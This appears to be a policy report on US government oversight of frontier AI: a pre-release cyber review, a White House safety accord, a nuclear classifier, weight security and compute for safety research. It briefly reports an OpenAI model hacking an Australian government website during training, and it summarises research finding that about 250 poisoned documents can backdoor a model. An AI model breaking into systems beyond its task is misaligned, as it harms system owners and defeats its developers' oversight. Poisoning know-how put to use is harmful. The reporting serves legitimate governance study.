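The government had earlier considered a review of up to 90 days. Gizmodo published the text of a May draft that Trump had hesitated to sign. Some of it survived almost unchanged, including a passage on giving rural hospitals and community banks access to covered models, but the length of the review changed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a change from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one.

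Thirty days is probably enough to run a fixed set of capability tests, but it is short for repeated rounds of testing and repairing safeguards. UK AISI's rounds with OpenAI in 2025 lasted about as long as the abandoned 90-day period. However, a company that holds back a finished model for three months may lose most of its lead over a rival. The shorter period makes developers more likely to volunteer, and section 3 doesn't prevent the agencies from continuing to test a model after the partners have it, if the developer agrees.

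### One model from first contact to public release

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. If the developer follows the order, events might run as follows.

| Date | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The developer tells the government about the model and asks whether it is covered | Contact is voluntary, with no deadline |
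| January 2027 | Testers compare the model with the classified threshold, and the NSA director designates it as covered | Who decides, but not how quickly |
| 30 January | The government's period of access begins | This is the earliest date, 30 days before the partners' access |
| February | Agencies examine the model; the developer and the government choose trusted partners | The choice is joint, with no criteria in the order |
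| 1 March | Trusted partners receive the model | The developer sets the date |
| 1 April | The public receives the model | The developer sets the date, with no minimum gap after 1 March |

In the January step, someone has to test the model before the director can designate it, which seems to require access before the 30 days begin. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, describes the benchmarks as something "against which industry may assess their models", so companies might run the tests themselves, though their staff would presumably need security clearances. If the agencies run them instead, the government could have the model for considerably longer than 30 days in total.

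In this example, 61 days pass between the start of the government's access and the public launch, and the order accounts for only the first 30. If the agencies found something alarming on 25 February, they could ask the developer to wait. Many developers would agree, but section 3 gives the agencies no power to require a delay.

### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. A White House official said the framework was complete by then, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed a group of invited companies on 4 August and told them the White House would not publish the framework. Only companies that are part of the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to this arrangement.

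Accounts differ on how much the leading developers knew beforehand. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen details as the meeting approached. Both could be true if officials had shown the companies an early draft but withheld the final text. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of its conversations, so they had less opportunity to influence the text.

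Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the White House meetings, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. Leaving out open models is a significant gap. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, so defenders would benefit most from a warning about these models.

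Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns on the limits of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

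The government had to supply an index describing each record. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record covering the framework's legal authority. It withheld that draft partly to protect legal advice, so the public still does not know what legal basis the government relies on.

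The index also seems to contradict what officials implied in the summer. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. A White House spokesperson later defended the secrecy by arguing that the government need not share material widely simply because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Yet in October the government included among its grounds the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, or parts of it may have been classified from the start. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

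### Signs that the system is in use

The other 28 records are the best public evidence that companies and the government are using the arrangement. They are messages to AI developers, almost all emails, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. This suggests that the written rules partly formalised an existing practice. Semafor had also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations that had already begun.

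The government said it withheld these messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In the joint selection, then, a developer apparently proposes organisations it already does business with, and the government approves them. The index does not identify the developers, the models or the partners, and 28 messages could concern many models or only a few.

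Other evidence is thinner. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models were already going through the review when the group sued. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part. Taken literally, "all" would cover far more than the models that pass a cyber threshold.

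Protect Democracy also claims that the government now decides which developers may release a model and which of their customers may use it. The 28 messages support the claim about customers, at least during the early-access period. Nobody has produced evidence that the government has blocked a public release under the framework, and a company could cite section 3(c) as a strong argument against any official who claims that the order lets him block one.

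### The argument over secrecy

The administration has good reason to keep parts of the system secret. Stan reports the argument that publication would show adversaries what the government checks. A developer could also adjust a model to score just below a published threshold, avoiding the review without making the model much safer. A list of trusted partners would help spies decide where to break in, because those organisations hold unreleased hacking models, and it would reveal each company's best customers to rival developers.

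Twenty-eight organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but the signatories want its standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. They argue that Congress needs these to write its own rules, and that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

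Secrecy also hurts the framework itself, which depends on companies volunteering. Some in the industry worry that companies the White House did not brief will stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. A small developer whose model turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking would be a valuable participant, but it might not know whom to call or what would happen to its model afterwards.

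Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". This overstates what the text of the order says, since no company needs a licence. But his complaint is harder to dismiss when outsiders cannot read the framework or see how officials use their discretion.

Another objection is that the NSA helps to set the standard and its director then decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.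 Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that this would take extra time and resources, which would be difficult if the assessors had to work within the same 30 days.

As this proposal shows, people with clearances could carry out outside checks without full publication. There are strong reasons to keep the test questions, the exact threshold and the names of partners secret. The reasons are much weaker for the rules on who may become a partner, how long an agency may keep a model and what it may do with the results, because an attacker would learn little from those rules. A seven-page document may well contain both kinds of material, but the government maintains that no passage can be separated and released.

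### Early access for defenders

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Releasing it to everyone on the same day favors attackers, because they need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find and fix as many as possible. Early access gives defenders time to run the model on their own code, confirm which reported flaws are real, and write and distribute fixes to users before attackers get the model.

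Anthropic was already doing this before the order. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing and released Claude Mythos, the model that UK AISI tested on a cyber range, only to selected partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) mentions the restricted release as background to the framework. The partners included big technology companies and banks. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Section 3 of the order adopted a similar approach, and gave the government earlier access and a say in who the partners are.

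OpenAI's counterpart is a programme called Daybreak. When OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it said it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and roll out less restrictive cyber safeguards. Looser safeguards matter to defenders because a security team often has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to help.

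The head start helps only to the extent that repairs reach users. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but its customers can take months to install the update. Publishing a repair can even increase the risk to customers who delay, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The order therefore also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing flaws.

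### Whether early access favours large firms

A bank or technology company that receives a model weeks before its competitors may gain a commercial advantage as well as better security. The same model can usually write software and analyse documents, and unless the terms of access forbid it, a partner could learn to use these abilities while its competitors wait. The order does not limit early access to defence. One of its stated purposes is "to promote secure innovation", which could cover much ordinary product development. If partners come from developers' customer lists, an organisation that cannot afford to be a significant customer may never become a partner.

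The best reply is that when a large company repairs a flaw in its operating system or cloud service, every hospital and small business using it benefits, including those that could not have used the model themselves. Keeping the group small also reduces the chance of a leak. The White House says in its fact sheet that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and the order separately tells CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate".

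That reply is persuasive for widely used software, but less so for a water utility that runs old, uncommon control equipment, because large partners have little reason to look for flaws in it. Such a utility would probably need skilled people as well as a model, to check the results and make repairs without shutting off the water. Whether the order helps it depends on how many small operators get access, and the administration has published no figure.

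The federation's other proposal addresses fairness directly. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. A utility could then see whether it qualified, and complain if officials had passed it over. Published criteria would not reveal who the partners are, so the government would lose little of the secrecy it has good reason to want.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

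The accord of 29 September covers dangers that a pre-release review would miss. By then the public knew that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training, when no release was imminent. Only the developer can notice such behaviour as it happens.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories besides Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 White House pledges, are not among them.

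The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
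2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies have long checked their financial accounts in much the same way. The design makes sense because an engineer who finds a dangerous fault just before a launch may be under pressure to play it down, and an auditor who reports directly to the board gives the warning another way to get there. The design is broader than the order because it covers biological and chemical dangers and the whole of training. But the reports go to a company's own board, and the four layers do not require anyone to send them to the government or publish them.

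The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves room for making the steps law later. AP noted that companies were already taking or had promised some of these measures, so part of what the accord adds is that the main rivals publicly accepted the same list.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he doubted it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies will also choose their own external auditors, and presumably pay them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they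 are bound by professional standards and overseen by regulators, and the accord provides neither for auditors of AI models.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, lists them as follows.

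| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

The order of the deadlines is a little odd, since each company should have its auditor a month before it needs the minimum standards. The auditor may therefore begin without settled standards to audit against. This could be useful if auditors help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The board committee's meeting has the same deadline as the standards, so its first review may cover plans more than results. The wording on the meeting is also weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it in time.

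Outsiders will find some of these steps easier to check than others. A company can name its auditor without revealing anything sensitive, and people will notice if it does not. But the minimum standards are internal, so a company could adopt weak ones without outsiders knowing. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to check the 2023 pledges from outside.

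## What expertise can governments give AI companies?

The White House accord calls for companies to write their own internal controls, so they need to know what those controls should catch. For some dangers, that knowledge is secret and governments hold nearly all of it. Government agencies can help companies recognise dangerous requests and protect their models from theft by foreign states.

### Knowledge that stays in government

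Knowledge of nuclear weapons is the clearest example of expertise governments can give AI companies. Developers have difficulty checking a model's answers against classified facts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), developers who lack realistic information about threats also struggle to work out how harm could happen, design tests for it, and decide what result should worry them.

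Governments can also know more than companies about foreign intelligence services. A company knows only about the attacks it detects on its own network, whereas an agency such as the NSA can follow the same attackers across many networks. The agency often cannot explain how it knows something without exposing its sources, but CSET points out that it can still describe how to protect a site without revealing who is spying on it.

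Secrecy also makes the help hard to use. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), notes that Google already handles classified data but newer AI companies may lack the facilities. An engineer with a security clearance can read a secret report, but can't explain it to the uncleared colleagues who have to fix the problem.

### The nuclear classifier

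Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) got around this difficulty by building a classifier with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The work began in April 2024, when the NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA disclosed the findings.

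After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. It could do this because an expert can describe a suspicious question without giving the answer. In an invented example, a hospital's question about radiation shielding would be ordinary, but a series of questions about working weapons-grade metal out of sight of inspectors would be suspicious.

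Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and then had to show that it worked. The NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more like them, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

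Anthropic reported on 21 August 2025 that, in preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

All the classifier's errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which produced an error rate of 3.8% on the whole set, so about 73% of the set was harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. A set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. Raising no false alarms on 80 prompts is a good result, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still do so about one time in twenty.

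That uncertainty matters because real users almost never ask for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose people hold a million conversations that touch on nuclear topics, and 100 of them are attempts to get such help. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,900 conversations.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Genuine cases among all flags |
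|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless prompts would produce 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours to check them all, and would probably start skimming long before the end. If the company blocked flagged users automatically, it would lock out thousands of students, doctors and journalists. A rate of 3.7% would produce about 37,000 false alarms. Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

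#### The classifier in real use

Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. Real conversations were messier than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. Two stages make sense because the slower, more careful check only has to process flagged conversations.

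The classifier also caught some worrying prompts, although the example Anthropic gives comes from its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. The company gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. A detection rate would be hard to calculate, since nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Her argument is persuasive about secrets in the strict sense, but weaker about help that requires no secrets, because a model can gather scattered public facts and draw conclusions from them that nobody has published. Experts at workshops that the Frontier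 Model Forum held in 2025 raised this as a concern for the security of nuclear sites.

The same experts thought that a would-be bomb maker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. Stronger protection at nuclear sites might therefore reduce the danger more than a better classifier would. But a classifier costs less, so it is reasonable to have one as well.

#### After the launch

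Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It is unclear whether any has done so. The forum has since proposed designing tests of AI models for nuclear risks that use no classified information, which would let companies do more of the work themselves.

In July 2026, Anthropic was also recruiting its own analysts in nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). These specialists can make better use of government advice, but they can't replace it, because a private employer cannot give them access to classified information.

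By then Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down. Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the administration issued the order on 27 February 2026. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear what the review meant for the nuclear work. The dispute was unrelated to the classifier, but it put the partnership that produced the classifier in doubt.

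### Five levels of protection for model weights

Governments can also help companies keep their model weights from being stolen. RAND gave the field a common scale for this in 2024, in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. It ranks a company's security by the strongest attacker that the company could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who take whatever opportunity they find.
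3. Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

The scale is useful because a company can truthfully call its weights secure when it means only that ordinary criminals could not reach them. RAND set specific measures for each level, including 126 for levels 2 to 4. Mitch and colleagues compared these measures with existing security standards and found no detailed standard for some of the most important ones.

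One safeguard is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The limit has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers to customers, so engineers need to test it at full scale. Level 5 would require more, including tamper-resistant hardware that can hold an entire frontier model, and RAND suggests that government agencies help build prototypes.

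Leading companies are hard to place on RAND's scale from public information. The published security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mixture of standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its ASL-3 security standard (*System Card*, 2026), but ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's level 3. If CSET is right that China could steal the leading American models, their developers are below level 5, and probably below level 4.

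### Break-in tests by government hackers

Mitch and colleagues propose that government hackers do penetration testing for AI companies, which means trying to break into their networks with permission. CAISI tests models and products for faults, whereas these hackers would try to reach the model weights by any route a foreign agency might use.

Companies already hire private firms to test their defences by imitating attackers, and some have their own teams for this. Government teams have classified intelligence on how Chinese and Russian hackers work, so they can imitate those hackers more closely. Their tests also last longer. Private tests typically take two or three months, but the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, once spent about eight months testing a single federal agency's defences. Patient attackers can avoid setting off alarms by moving slowly, and a short test may never reveal that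 weakness.

The company and the agency would first agree on which systems are off limits and who may see the findings. RAND suggests starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers carry out their attacks openly alongside the company's defenders, so the defenders can see each step and check whether their monitoring detected it. At the end, the testers would give the company a prioritized list of repairs. With the company's consent, the government could publish common weaknesses without naming anyone.

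CISA and the NSA already offer some services free to other industries, so the burden on a developer would mostly be staff time and disruption. The government could struggle to find testers because its teams have trouble keeping staff, demand across the Defense Department is high, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Companies might also hesitate because the testers might see trade secrets or customers' data, and a bad result might bring closer government scrutiny.

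In 2025, government penetration testing of AI developers was still only a proposal. The closest existing service was the penetration testing that the NSA offers to defence contractors. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon deals that July, so some of them may have qualified. Any government tests of developers' networks since then may not be public, because neither side has much reason to announce them.

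### Background checks on staff

Strong network defences do little to stop an employee who already has access. RAND describes three ways the government could help a company vet people in sensitive jobs.

The most thorough vetting governments could offer for AI company employees is a full security clearance. Government investigators would look into the employee's background, and automated checks of criminal, financial and terrorism records would continue afterwards. But only US citizens are eligible, and AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad.

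A second option is for the government to conduct a narrower investigation, for example into links with foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. It would share its findings with the company, which would decide how to respond. The investigation could cover foreign nationals, but the agency conducting it would need new legal powers.

The simplest option is to screen names. The company submits a list, an agency compares it with security databases, and each person passes or fails. Port workers already go through these checks. Chemical plants used to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist, and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

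All three would add work for a government that already has a backlog of clearance investigations. They also raise questions of privacy and employment law. California, for instance, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. If two people in a company of 5,000 work for a foreign service, even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent employees, and a mistake can end someone's career. A database check also won't identify an employee who is careless or who later decides to sell the weights.

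Some companies have reportedly begun vetting staff themselves. RAND presents the government's part as a recommendation, with no existing programme built for AI developers.

### What companies give in return

Companies have helped agencies most visibly by finding flaws in government computers. In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the Mythos model on highly secure government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The model found vulnerabilities within hours, though the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

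Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA, but the agency declined to comment. The two accounts differ considerably, because an attacker cannot exploit every flaw. In both, the agencies learned something about their own systems that they had not found themselves.

The intelligence agencies may also have become dependent on Anthropic. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that the White House had allowed the company to keep supplying the NSA despite the ban. The agencies were short of the newest chips, and Mythos could run on older ones.

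Anthropic has also offered its engineers' support to scientists using Claude under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in research. Three of the NNSA's laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, were already working AI into their research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. The aim is scientific, but the laboratories' staff also get practice with the kind of model they may later have to assess.

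Joint training is less common. CISA has run tabletop exercises with the AI industry, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined cyberattack. Briefings from AI companies could be especially useful to the Department of Homeland Security. CSET considers the department the natural leader in preparing for AI emergencies but thinks it needs more AI expertise to do the job.

There is little public evidence of secondments, in which a company lends an employee to an agency for a fixed period. The agreement between the US and British institutes to exchange staff involves only governments, and Michael Kratsios's suggested "tours of duty" at CAISI would be temporary government jobs. A secondment would give the agency someone who knows how a frontier company works from the inside. But the employee would expect to return to the company, so rival developers might reasonably object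 to giving that person access to an unreleased model.

### Too few specialists, or too close a relationship

Agencies can't match the companies' knowledge of AI, and a poorly informed agency might give bad advice. How much this matters depends on the task. The NNSA's experts supplied the indicators and checked the labels for a classifier that Anthropic built, so they did not need to know how to do the engineering. Penetration testers need to know more, including where weights are stored and how engineers move them. Military teams have worked with national laboratories and universities on AI-specific tests since at least 2022, and a purple team exercise would let them learn from the company's staff.

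Capture is harder to guard against. An agency is captured when it starts to serve the industry it is supposed to examine, often because its officials depend on the companies or hope to work for them. In a request for ideas due by January 2026, the NNSA invited AI developers, whose models it may have to assess, to propose long-term partnerships for its own work. In August 2025, Anthropic appointed eleven former senators and senior officials, some of them from the Energy Department, to a council that would help deepen its partnerships with government (Anthropic, 2025). Companies commonly hire former officials, who know how agencies work, but serving officials may then hope for similar positions.

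The events of 2026 suggest that governments can also put pressure on companies. The administration banned Anthropic's technology from federal agencies and in June ordered the company to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. A captured government would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by switching the models off for all customers. A company that relies on agencies for nuclear advice, network testing and background checks may find it harder to refuse later government requests. Agencies could reduce the risks of both capture and government pressure by separating the staff who advise a company on safeguards from those who buy its products, though in a small specialist office they may be the same few people.

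## Who provides the computing power for safety and security research?

AI companies own most of the compute needed to study AI models. Government agencies and independent researchers get compute in four ways: public research computers, grants that come with cloud credits (prepaid use of a cloud company's machines), credits from AI developers, and tests on a developer's own machines. No single arrangement suits all research, because some studies require a model's weights and others only require using the model.

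### What different kinds of research need

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so researchers test the model by sending it requests over the internet. The developer charges for the text that goes in and out, and a thorough test can take thousands of requests. These researchers need the developer's permission and a way to pay. A supercomputer would not help them, because they have no weights to run on it.

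Researchers can do much more with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. They can retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, or record the numbers inside it as it works and trace how it reaches an answer. They may also train small models from scratch. This work requires processors they can control for days or weeks. Security matters less because the open model's weights are already public.

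Computing power is hardest to provide for research on confidential weights. A team looking for a backdoor inside an unreleased frontier model needs control of the processors, but if the weights leaked, a criminal or a foreign state could get the model. The weights therefore have to stay on well-protected machines, which are usually the developer's own.

The main arrangements divide the costs and the control as follows.

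| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may apply | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Federal agencies, with donations from companies | Researchers and teachers at US institutions, including non-profits, public agencies and some small companies | The researchers, once reviewers approve the project |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | The UK government | Depends on the call, but the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it | The researchers, once they win an award |
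| Alignment Project | UK AISI and a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies | Researchers from many disciplines, including some outside the UK | The researchers, with help from UK AISI |
| Developers' credits | The developer | Whoever meets the developer's conditions | The researchers, within the developer's terms of use |
| Tests on a developer's machines | Largely the developer, apart from the testers' salaries | Nobody applies; the two sides negotiate | Both sides, but the developer can end access |

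### The American public programme

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. Researchers apply through one website for computing time, data and models that agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation leads the programme with 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the foundation is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026).

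In September 2026 the foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The $7 million a year pays for coordination, a new website and user support, so the processors still have to come from elsewhere. NAIRR also lacks a firm legal basis, though MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law.

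NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. CSET estimated that the pilot's systems together had the computing power of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that many AI developers use. The systems contained about 29,000 graphics processors, so most were evidently much weaker than an H100. The combined power is enough for many university experiments, but hundreds of projects have to share it.

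Several companies also pledged credits or services to the pilot, some of them for particular uses.

| Company | Pledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models | General, including research on security and reliability |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General |
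| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change |

OpenAI's $1 million is the only one of these pledges reserved for research on AI's risks, and it is about 2% of what Nvidia and Microsoft pledged together. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, gave access to climate researchers. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported such restrictions when the pilot began. The pledges date from the pilot phase, and it is unclear how much of the credit remains.

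NAIRR gave safety more priority at the start. NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round prioritized safe, secure and trustworthy AI over other subjects and asked for work on testing systems and making them harder to attack. The 35 winning projects included studies of language model safety, and eight of the winners received time on Energy Department machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. A broader call opened in May 2024, with 13 focus areas listed in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together make up one area, while cancer treatment and advanced manufacturing are among the others.

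NSF's project totals do not separate safety and security research from other research. The share of projects on safety and security has probably fallen since the first round, though "interpretability, security and trust" is still one of NAIRR's four stated goals.

It is unclear whether the Energy Department's Genesis Mission supplies any compute for safety research. The department runs some of the country's most powerful public computers, but the mission's purpose is scientific discovery, not studying the security of AI models. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, told Bruch that the centre supports Genesis by giving more researchers access to computing and data, which is help from NAIRR to Genesis rather than the reverse.

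### The British public programme

AIRR consists mainly of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful supercomputer in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Neither machine was fully operational in July 2024, so the programme has grown quickly. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that the government is spending up to £2 billion on public computing until 2030 and plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by then (*Artificial Intelligence*).

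The ways to apply keep changing. According to the UK government, there were three at the end of 2025. One, Rapid Access, was for small and medium-sized companies developing AI products. Another, Gateway, provides computing time but no money, according to UKRI, the national research funding body, so a researcher without a salary from elsewhere could win an award and be unable to use it.

In June 2026 officials added an "open access" call to the guidance on AIRR (UK government, 2025). They closed the call on 17 July, the same day they added one for cloud access, and added the chipmaker AMD to the list of partners in August.

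UK AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls, because the UK government has promised it dedicated compute in a policy paper. The paper includes the same promise to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. It is unclear how much compute the institute gets, or what share of AIRR goes to safety research as a whole.

At least one published security result came from work on Isambard-AI. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used it to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. To learn this, the researchers had to train models on poisoned data rather than query a finished model, and a public supercomputer is well suited to such training.

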